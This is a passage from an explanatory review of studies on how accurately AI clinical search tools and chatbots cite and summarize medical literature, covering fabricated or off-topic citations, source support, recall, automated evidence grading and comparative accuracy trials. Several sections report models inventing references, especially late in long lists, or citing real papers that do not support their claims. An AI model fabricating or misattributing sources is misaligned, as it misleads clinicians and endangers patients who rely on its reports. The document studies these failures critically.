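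The order of the questions may have contributed, because ChatGPT had already written its account when the surgeons asked for references and had to find papers to fit it. Kutluay and Kondil ran a single session and present the result as a description of that one output. One session can't provide an average rate for ChatGPT, but it does show that a physician who asks for references at the end of a conversation should check them.

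### Real papers on the wrong subject

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, tested what happens when a user insists on citations from models without sources to consult. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The scenarios covered pairs of diseases that look alike at first, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy, for which a doctor without specialist experience would probably need help. The researchers then looked up every PubMed identifier (the number PubMed gives each record) in the models' answers.

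When they weren't told to cite sources, the models gave almost no identifiers. GPT-4.1 produced two, both for papers in unrelated fields, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3 produced none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year only. One of them, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matched over 600 PubMed records. The researchers estimate that it takes two to five minutes to work out which paper such a reference means.

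Three models were then told to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the most, with 577 different identifiers. Of these, 88 (15.3%) belonged to papers on neuromuscular disease, 455 (78.9%) belonged to papers in other fields, and 34 (5.9%) did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse, with 11.8% and 10.4% of their identifiers belonging to papers on neuromuscular disease.

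Only 5.9% of the identifiers were non-existent, but this is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because PubMed assigns its numbers in sequence and holds so many records that an invented number of a plausible size will usually belong to some paper. A tool that checked only whether each identifier existed would have passed 94% of this list. The 15.3% is far more than random numbers would yield, since papers on neuromuscular disease are a tiny part of PubMed, so the model must have remembered some identifiers, exactly or approximately.

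Even 15.3% is a generous estimate of how many citations were useful, because a paper counted as relevant if it concerned neuromuscular disease at all, and the researchers did not check in this part of the study whether it supported the claim. On the other hand, they classified each citation by its identifier alone, so if the model gave the wrong identifier for a suitable paper, the citation counted as belonging to another field. Kutluay and Kondil would have recorded it as a real paper with an error in its details. Some of the 455 may be of this kind.

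Ahmed and colleagues argue that such citations are worse than none, because a clinician who checks one finds a real paper and may not notice that it concerns a different disease. This seems right for a clinician who only checks that the link works. A clinician who reads the title will usually notice a paper from another specialty, but could miss one on a related disease.

As a remedy, the researchers built a database of facts taken from 4,512 PubMed records and from curated references, with a source attached to every fact. When GPT-4.1 wrote its answers from this database, all 203 identifiers it cited were relevant. When the same model received much of the same material as plain text, it produced no verifiable citations. The researchers conclude that traceability requires a structured database. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the plain text came without PubMed identifiers,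 so the model had none to pass on. A retrieval system that keeps each passage with its reference, as clinical search tools generally do, doesn't have this problem.

Every system that cites the literature also inherits its faults. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers in an open-access archive between January 2023 and February 2026, found fabricated references in peer-reviewed papers, at an accelerating rate. These references are often correctly formatted and name real researchers. Even when a search tool accurately cites a real review article, a physician who looks for the study behind the review's claim may therefore find that it does not exist. Published studies can also rely on doubtful data. Gibson and colleagues, cited by Ahmed and colleagues, identified 124 peer-reviewed studies that built clinical prediction models on public datasets of unverified origin.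 Three of those models have entered clinical practice.

### Does the source support the statement?

Checking by hand whether thousands of citations support the text they are attached to is slow and expensive. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system that automates this check. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the method in detail.

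In SourceCheckup, GPT-4 uses a medical web page to write a question that the page can answer. Each model being tested then answers the question and lists its sources. In the 2024 version, the researchers used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions.

Next, GPT-4 splits the answer into statements that a reader could check one at a time. According to one answer, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a certain gene variant had documented disease from iron overload. This became two statements, one for men and one for women, because a source might contain only one of the figures.

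The software then downloads every cited page, and GPT-4 compares each statement with each page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page contains the information, and an answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are supported.

Under this rule, a statement passes even if the supporting page was listed for a different sentence, but a true and well-known statement fails if none of the cited pages contains it. Wu and colleagues chose to measure support instead of truth because experts may disagree about whether a medical claim is true, and a supported claim at least gives the reader a source to judge.

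The method depends on whether GPT-4 can judge if a source supports a statement, so the researchers had doctors check its work. One doctor reviewed 100 of the generated questions and found that all matched their pages and had answers. A doctor also checked 330 extracted statements and found that all appeared in the original answers and that GPT-4 had missed only six others.

Three doctors then judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with each doctor in 81% to 88% of cases, or about 85% on average, and the doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average. GPT-4 therefore performed about as well as another doctor on the panel would have. It agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, but comparing that figure with 85.2% favors GPT-4, because a majority vote evens out individual doctors' mistakes. The doctors disagreed with each other on roughly one pair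 in seven, which shows that whether a source supports a statement is partly a matter of judgment.

In another check, doctors reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed with it on 105. This suggests that GPT-4 rarely marked supported statements as unsupported, but the check could not find unsupported statements that GPT-4 had missed. The 284 pairs came from the Mayo Clinic and Reddit questions, so the doctors did not test GPT-4 on the UpToDate questions, which are closest to what clinicians ask.

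The published version covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. In its best-known result, about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across all the models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

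The 2024 version tested GPT-4 with Bing search. With search, 99% of the web addresses worked, compared with 41% to 69% of those that models gave from memory, but only 69.4% of statements were supported. Close to 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported with search, compared with around 30% for the Reddit questions, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources. The models' answers to the more technical UpToDate questions were also less well supported than their answers to the Mayo Clinic ones.

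### From single statements to whole answers

A tool can do well on individual statements and still give many flawed answers. If an answer has ten statements, and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For nine in ten such answers to be fully supported, each statement would need about a 99% chance of being supported.

However, SourceCheckup's results don't fit the assumption of independence. GPT-4 with search averaged 6.18 statements per answer, and 69.4% of the statements were supported. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, about 10% of answers (0.694^6.18) would have been fully supported, but 54.3% were. Short answers are more likely to be fully supported than long ones, but this can't plausibly explain such a large gap, because a typical answer would have needed fewer than two statements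 to reach 54.3%. The unsupported statements must have clustered in some of the answers.

Unsupported statements made up 30.6% of all statements, and all of them were in the 45.7% of answers that were not fully supported. If those answers were of average length, about two-thirds of their statements were unsupported (30.6 / 45.7).

Much of the clustering comes from answers without any sources. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the researchers had asked for them, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If these answers were of average length and made up exactly 20% of the total, they account for roughly two-thirds of all unsupported statements. Under the same assumptions, about 87% of statements in the remaining answers were supported, and 68% of those answers were fully supported. If each statement's support were independent of the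 others, only 42% of those answers would be fully supported, so some clustering remains. Hard questions probably explain part of it, as the gap between the Mayo Clinic and Reddit results suggests. A poor search can also leave a whole answer without good sources.

The clustering affects how much a physician learns from checking a single citation. By the same estimates, a sourced answer has a 68% chance of being fully supported before any checks. If the physician checks one statement at random and it holds up, the chance rises only to about 78% (0.68 / 0.87). A failed check is more informative. In the sourced answers that were not fully supported, around four in ten statements were unsupported, so a physician who finds one bad citation should expect others. These percentages come from an old model, but any tool whose failures cluster will show the same pattern.

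### Newer models and a stricter test

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 14 newer or smaller models in *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026) to find out whether a clinician could verify an answer without opening another document. Each model had to attach a short, word-for-word quotation from its source to every clinical claim.

The researchers had an LLM write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One model selected the relevant guideline sections in advance, and all 14 models received the same selection, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. Software checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting. Another LLM then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and judged whether the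 quotations supported every point of the claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully backed by their quotations | Claims fully backed after a further search of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
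| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims and supported at least part of 97.7%. The claims without full support weren't necessarily wrong, but their quotations usually left something out. For example, a claim might recommend a statin for a certain group and say when to recheck their cholesterol, with a quotation that convincingly supports only the recommendation.

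For the last column, the researchers then searched the sections the model had read for quotations that would fully support the remaining claims. This raised Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the missing support was in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of it. The search found no full support for about 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 7% of GPT-5.4's.

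Those remainders are the closest equivalent to SourceCheckup's 30%, because both measure whether the source as a whole contains the claim. They suggest that the models have improved a good deal, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues made the task easier in two important ways. They took the questions from guidelines that could answer them, and the models didn't have to find the sources themselves. A physician's question may have no good answer in any guideline, and a model is then more likely to fill the gaps from memory.

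Zhang and colleagues describe less encouraging results from VERICITE, a 2026 test that checked medical citations sentence by sentence. Only a minority of the cited claims followed from their sources.

Such results can depend heavily on what counts as support. When Ahmed and colleagues audited their own database system, GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the abstracts of the cited papers and found two contradictions. In one, the claim gave the frequency of an antibody as 6%, but the cited paper put it at 4.2%. The researchers report 99% agreement on claim support, but that figure includes every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. Only 53% of the claims followed directly from the abstract. For another 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not make the claim, though the full papers might have supported some of these.

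These tests of support all used either general-purpose models or systems that researchers had built, so they don't show how often OpenEvidence's references support the sentences that cite them.

### Right paper, wrong question

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison's pharmacy school, and colleagues studied how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources when answering questions about drugs. They reviewed the existing research on the product and asked it specific questions about drug treatment. Their paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* on practical uses of AI. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, praises the team for examining errors in these summaries, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

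*UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes two serious problems that researchers found with OpenEvidence. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When the researchers asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply to the question.

The miscarriage answer misapplied a finding. Treatment depends on factors such as how far the pregnancy had progressed and whether the miscarriage is complete, so a sound study of one group of patients can be a poor guide for another. An audit of whether the paper existed would have counted the citation as a success. SourceCheckup might have done the same, since it compares statements with sources but doesn't check whether the source suits the question.

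Doses are a particular risk in summaries because the correct dose of a drug can depend on whether the patient takes a tablet or an injection, whether it is the first dose or a later one, and how well the patient's kidneys work. If the tool leaves out the condition attached to a dose, even a number copied correctly from the paper can be dangerous.

A small set of targeted questions can't show how often OpenEvidence makes such mistakes, and the product may have changed since the team tested it. But the examples show that these errors can reach users of a tool whose references are almost all real. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools "in tandem with other resources." For a dose, this can be quick, because a pharmacist can compare the number with the drug's official label. The miscarriage answer takes longer to check, because the clinician has to suspect a problem, open the study and read whom it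 enrolled.

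## Does the tool find the right studies, and can clinicians see how they were chosen?

General-purpose chatbots miss many of the studies that experts consider relevant, and clinicians can see little about how any AI search tool chooses what to cite. Even if every cited paper is real and supports its sentence, a summary can mislead by leaving out a trial that would have changed its conclusion.

Researchers judge a search by its precision, the share of cited papers that are relevant, and its recall, the share of relevant papers it found. Suppose ten trials have compared apixaban with warfarin in people with failing kidneys, and a tool cites five papers, including four of those trials. Its precision is 4/5, or 80%, and its recall is 4/10, or 40%. If those four trials found less bleeding with apixaban but the largest of the six missing trials found no difference, the summary will be too favorable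 to apixaban, even though it reports the four trials correctly. A physician can estimate precision by reading the five titles. To estimate recall, they would have to know about the other six trials, which usually means running another search.

Low recall is sometimes harmless. The missing trials may agree with the cited ones, or the answer may cite a systematic review that pooled all ten.

### How many of the relevant studies do the tools find?

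*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared PubMed with ChatGPT-5, which could search the web, and with Elicit, Consensus and Scite, three AI tools made for finding research papers. The questions covered four topics within a type of pacemaker treatment for heart failure, each either broad or specific and either long established or still emerging. The researchers worded each question in several ways and took up to ten papers from each search. Three heart-rhythm specialists then rated the papers without knowing where they came from. For each topic, the specialists also picked 12 key references: the ten best original studies, the best systematic review and the best meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies.

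ChatGPT-5 did best, with a median list in which 90% of the papers were relevant and 60% were key references, compared with 20% and 10% for Scite. Both figures measure precision, so they don't show how many key references a tool missed. A list of ten papers with six key references contains only half of the 12 the specialists chose, so even the best tool typically left out about half of the papers they considered most important. The specialists could choose only from papers that the tools or four published systematic reviews had found, so the study could not detect an important paper that all these sources had missed. The wording of the question made no significant difference, which is reassuring for clinicians with no training in searching.

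The researchers also tested ChatGPT-5's recall against the four systematic reviews, which contained 59 clinical studies in total. They asked it for as many studies as each review contained, and it found 25 of the 59 (42%). The specialists rated 18 of the 34 missing studies as relevant and seven as key references. ChatGPT-5 also listed 34 references that were not in the reviews. Seven of these were key references, so the reviews had gaps too.

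ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten of the 59 references, all of them after the eleventh reference on a list. Nine were among the last 11 references on a single list of 22 about a broad, emerging topic. The researchers suggest that fabrication starts when a user asks for more references than the available evidence can supply. A clinician can reduce this risk by asking for a short list, but on a subject with dozens of trials, a short list will miss many relevant studies.

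In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of medicine in July 2026. They chose 20 Cochrane reviews that had come out after the models' training data ended and turned each review's question into three prompts, which differed only in whether the user claimed at the start to be a patient, a clinician or a researcher who synthesizes evidence. Each prompt asked for individual studies and told the chatbot not to use reviews. Three chatbots with web search answered every prompt four times, giving 720 answers, and the researchers compared the cited studies with those Cochrane's reviewers had included.

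| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Precision (cited studies that Cochrane had included) | Recall (Cochrane's studies that the answer cited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% |

Gemini had the highest precision and the lowest recall. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so an answer that cites four can include at most 18% of the studies in a review of that size. A clinician who judged the lists by how relevant the papers looked would have preferred Gemini's.

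The user's stated role mattered less than the choice of chatbot. Average recall was 36.1% for patients, 38.6% for clinicians and 42.8% for researchers, who also received longer lists. A doctor who mentions their job may therefore get a slightly less complete list than a researcher asking the same question. Repeating a question also changed the list. When Gemini answered the same prompt twice, on average only 56% of the Cochrane studies it cited appeared in both answers. For ChatGPT, the figure was 80%.

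All the answers together cited 74.2% of Cochrane's studies, compared with 39.2% for an average single answer, so asking more than one chatbot helps. The studies that no answer cited tended to be small. After allowing for a study's age, citations and open-access status, Liu and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of participants raised the odds of retrieval by 50%. Favoring large trials is often sensible because their results are more precise. However, large trials often exclude people with severe kidney disease, so a physician with such a patient may depend on small ones.

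These recall figures come from a demanding test. Cochrane's reviewers search far more thoroughly than clinicians do between appointments, and a clinician wouldn't normally forbid a chatbot to cite reviews. But the chatbots may have found some studies by reading Cochrane reviews despite the instruction, and Claude mentioned one in 27.5% of its answers.

In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, librarians tested six AI tools, including OpenEvidence, in August and September 2024, so the results are a baseline for older products. They asked for papers on diets meant to protect patients with weak immune systems from infection, and on a method of checking that patients understand their instructions when they leave the hospital. All the papers OpenEvidence cited were relevant. Two basic PubMed searches returned 134 papers, of which only 41 were relevant, but those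 41 included 31 that no AI tool had cited. Perplexity, a general AI search engine, found 42 relevant papers, but this took 44 prompts.

The librarians also calculated that any one searcher had an 87% chance of seeing a given citation with OpenEvidence and a 21% chance with ChatGPT. A consistent tool is easier to audit, although it can omit the same trial every time. The librarians were concerned that the AI tools returned about five references per reply on both a neglected topic and a popular one, whereas PubMed returns few papers on the first and thousands on the second. A clinician who sees five references can't tell how many other papers exist.

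In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 papers published in leading medical journals in the second half of 2025 and asked for ten key references for each. They classified 47.8% of the 2,000 references as complete misses, ranging from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. A complete miss had no correct identifier or link and was missing from the original paper's reference list. This much-quoted figure mostly measures something other than retrieval, since a real and relevant paper with garbled identifiers could count as a complete miss. The overlap with the original papers' reference lists, only about 21%, is more informative about retrieval, but it is still a harsh standard because two experts could reasonably choose different key references. Asking the chatbots to confirm their details did not appear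 to help.

None of these four studies measured the recall of OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI against a systematic review, so users don't know how many relevant studies the tools typically miss.

### What a reference list does not show

Clinicians can't tell from a reference list which journals a tool had no license to read. OpenEvidence has announced agreements with several large publishers. Open Pharma, which promotes openness in research funded by drug companies, says OpenEvidence also has an agreement with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American group that publishes cancer guidelines. Open Pharma asks how anyone can be confident that the summaries represent all the evidence when OpenEvidence does not have access to every journal.

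A reference also looks the same whether the system used the full paper or only the abstract. OpenEvidence probably has the full text of some papers and only the abstracts of others, so clinicians can't tell which papers are most worth opening.

Clinicians know only the outline of how OpenEvidence ranks papers. Open Pharma describes a hierarchy that favors guidelines, systematic reviews and phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede a drug's approval. It asks whether this hierarchy undervalues studies of patients in ordinary care. Such studies may be the most relevant evidence for a 79-year-old with failing kidneys, whom many trials would have excluded. In August 2023, OpenEvidence announced a feature called "Why Was This Source Cited?". This kind of explanation can help a clinician judge a cited paper, but it can't show why another paper is missing.

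Some of the people best qualified to investigate the ranking can't use the tool. UBC Wiki quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who can't get access because she doesn't have the identification number that the US government issues to health professionals. She can't assess the tool's sources or the precision of its searches, so she doesn't know whether to recommend it.

It is also unclear how the tools handle retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because of serious errors or misconduct. PubMed labels retracted papers, so a tool that uses its records could filter them out. But OpenEvidence (2026) does not mention a check for retractions in its press release on EvidenceGrade, its system for rating evidence. Liu and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots cited 143 studies that Cochrane's reviewers had excluded. Eight of these were in a category that includes retracted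 and withdrawn trials, but also unpublished trials, duplicate reports and similar cases.

OpenEvidence (2024) states that its answers and advertisements come from "fully unconnected systems" and that advertisers can never influence the answers. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), drawing on NBC News reporting, confirms that makers of drugs and medical devices pay for the advertisements. None of this suggests that advertisers influence the answers, but outsiders cannot verify the separation, and the company reserves the right to change its advertising policy at any time.

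Even if advertising had no effect on the answers, it could still influence the physicians who read them. OpenEvidence's policy allows contextual advertisements, which are usually matched to what the reader is viewing, and native advertisements, which resemble the surrounding content. A physician who asks about apixaban could receive an accurate answer with an advertisement for apixaban beside it. In a JAMA Viewpoint article, Singh and Mello warn that advertisements next to relevant questions can influence what clinicians do. They call for clear labels, strict limits on matching advertisements to particular questions, and oversight by health systems and professional organizations. In its policy, OpenEvidence promises labels but sets no limit on matching. Nadler said in May 2026 that the company was developing a version without advertising for large health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's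 *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

### Can software grade the evidence?

OpenEvidence developed EvidenceGrade because AI summaries tend to obscure differences in the quality of their sources. A claim that cites a small observational study can be stated just as confidently as one that cites a large randomized trial. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. The model bases its grade on the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

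| Grade | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| A | Randomized trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run studies that follow patients over time, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations, such as modest size or a laboratory result in place of an outcome that patients would notice |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or better studies with several serious limitations |
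| D | Case reports, laboratory and animal research, or reasoning from how a drug works |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

Software can do much of this work well. Papers usually state their design and number of participants, and a model can compare results across 20 papers far faster than a clinician can. A physician who sees a D grade under a confident answer has good reason to be cautious. The company also points out that formal reviews with graded evidence cover only a fraction of the questions clinicians ask. Without software, the rest would usually have no grade.

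EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, the method that Cochrane, the World Health Organization and most major guideline groups use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Cochrane's reviewers apply GRADE after a search designed to find every relevant trial, whereas EvidenceGrade covers whatever OpenEvidence has retrieved. GRADE also requires raters to consider publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to go unpublished, which is not on Nadler's list of what the model weighs. If the search misses a large trial that contradicts the others, the remaining papers will look more consistent, and the grade may go up.

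GRADE panels also rate each outcome separately. The evidence that apixaban prevents strokes in people with failing kidneys may be weaker or stronger than the evidence on bleeding, and one letter for the whole answer can't show both. The definition of an A also includes guidelines with strong recommendations, but under GRADE, a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for example when a treatment might save a life and has little risk. An A based on such a guideline would overstate how much is known.

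Expert judgment is an imperfect standard for testing the grades. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference from the publisher of the *British Medical Journal*, advises that GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically" and that two people may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This doesn't rule out automation, and the group behind GRADE is developing its own tool, GRADErater (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). A fair test would check whether the software disagrees with experts more often than experts disagree with each other. OpenEvidence's press release gives no such comparison and calls the feature "a starting point".

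In a later press release, OpenEvidence describes the feature as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers". An answer can therefore misstate a dose from an excellent trial and still carry an A. A busy reader could easily miss this distinction.

### Fabricated references in the published literature

Search tools and evidence graders both depend on papers citing real sources. *Fabricated citations*, an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in May 2026, measured how often references are fabricated. Their software compared each reference with the PubMed record it pointed to. When the two didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and classified the reference as fabricated if none of them contained it.

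The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, or one in 24,000. They were in 2,810 of about 2.47 million papers, or one in 880. At these rates, a clinician who looks up a random reference in a random paper will almost never find a fabricated one.

But fabricated references have become much more common than the average suggests. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This matters for search tools because they favor new research. Lotan and colleagues found that OpenEvidence cited mostly recent papers, about 33 per answer. If an answer cited 33 typical papers from 2023, the chance that at least one contained a fabricated reference would be about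 1%, compared with about 11% for 33 papers from early 2026 (1 − (276/277)³³). The true figure for OpenEvidence is probably lower, because it also favors high-impact journals, which may check references more carefully.

A fabricated reference in a cited paper does harm only if the tool repeats the claim attached to it. The tool is most likely to do this with review articles, which consist largely of claims about other papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 60% of the 30 references checked by software were fabricated. The fabricated references were all tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

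Filtering out retracted papers would remove few of those with fabricated references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. Most will probably never be retracted, and perhaps shouldn't be. Of the flagged papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that many were likely honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool wrote. He considers a correction more proportionate than a retraction when such references are incidental to the findings.

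The count is uncertain because the software's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated may be real. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the paper lacked considerable detail about its methods. The audit also could not establish what caused the growth. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause, but paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) may also have contributed.

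The larger error is probably an undercount. The researchers did not estimate how many fabricated references their software missed, and they excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so many fabricated references were probably in the excluded group. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), found a 2025 rate of 0.27% in the same archive. If that is a share of references, it is about one in 370, roughly 20 times the rate the Lancet figures imply for late 2025.

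Topaz and colleagues want journals to check references automatically before peer review, and indexing services to add warnings to the records of affected papers. Search companies could use those warnings when they rank papers. They could also run the same kind of check themselves on the papers they retrieve.

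## How accurate are the answers, and why do the studies disagree?

It is still unclear how often clinical search tools give wrong answers in everyday use, and two prominent studies disagree about whether they are better than general-purpose models. On 12 June 2026, a team from NYU Langone Health in New York reported that general-purpose models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Later that month, a second team reported that physicians preferred OpenEvidence. The real clinical questions in the first study came from users of a general-purpose model, while those in the second came from users of a clinical search tool.

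Smaller studies of OpenEvidence have mostly been favorable. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate. The clinicians were the study's own authors and knew which product they were judging. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, the review of 11 early evaluations, found that OpenEvidence did best on questions that guidelines cover and was less consistent in complex cases.

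### The NYU study

The first version of the study, by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), used only public test questions. Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* objected, and the researchers added a private set. The final design compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in three tests, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

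The first test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question has one correct answer, so software could mark the responses.

The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI published with scoring criteria for each. The same models that were being tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the answers by majority vote.

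For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT. They added a sixth system, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which gave 1,800 ratings (100 questions × 6 systems × 3 raters).

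The general-purpose models scored highest on all three tests. On the real questions, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.27 for AI Overviews, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

The two public tests are weak evidence. Published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data (known as contamination), and the model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. The researchers also tested the clinical tools on at least some of these questions between September and November 2025, but tested the general-purpose models in February 2026, after newer versions had become available. One reviewer argued that the clinicians' ratings should be the study's main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

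Contamination can't explain the results of the third test, because NYU had never published those questions. But the clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89–95% of their scores were within one point of each other. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 questions are too few to detect a difference in rare errors.

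UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions. If the clinicians gave every refusal the lowest score, its other answers would have averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's overall score. The clinicians may have scored refusals more leniently, in which case that average would be lower. Still, declining a question that a tool's sources don't cover is a different fault from answering it badly.

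The researchers concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge", because it scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84. The raters' comments on low-scoring answers suggest that it also left out safety information, which is a more serious problem. When the researchers sorted these comments by type of error, OpenEvidence accounted for 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information, 13 of the 18 about disorganized answers, and only four of the 20 about factual errors. The comments were optional, so these counts are rough.

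### The Real-POCQi study

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The question set, called Real-POCQi, samples 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half with details about a patient and half without. An LLM reworded each question slightly to protect privacy. The general-purpose models had web search switched on.

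OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Just over half had OpenEvidence accounts. Each physician received questions from their own specialty and saw two answers side by side, in the same format and without the systems' names. They judged which answer was better and by how much, or called a tie, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. This produced 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

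The main result for each system is its win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Suppose raters compare OpenEvidence with other models 20 times. They prefer OpenEvidence's answer nine times and the other model's four times, and they call seven ties. The win difference is (9 − 4)/20, or 25 percentage points. Five wins, no losses and 15 ties would give the same figure. The researchers weighted the results so that each of a system's three opponents counted equally.

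OpenEvidence led on all five measures. Its win difference on accuracy was 24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. The table shows OpenEvidence's results in the main analysis, in a stricter version that counted only answers rated "much better" as wins, and among a separate group of raters who also saw the citations.

| Measure | Text only (main analysis) | Text only, "much better" ratings | Text with citations |
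|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 9.6 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 19.9 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 19.0 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 17.3 | 51.6 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 11.8 | 59.7 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead is a difference in wins, so it doesn't mean the tool made 24.7% fewer errors. The two answers in a pair may both be right or both be wrong. OpenEvidence won only 38.1% of its accuracy comparisons with Claude, and in the rest the rater called a tie or preferred Claude. The difference in wins also doesn't measure how often a tool makes a mistake as dangerous as the heart-drug dose that the Wisconsin researchers found.

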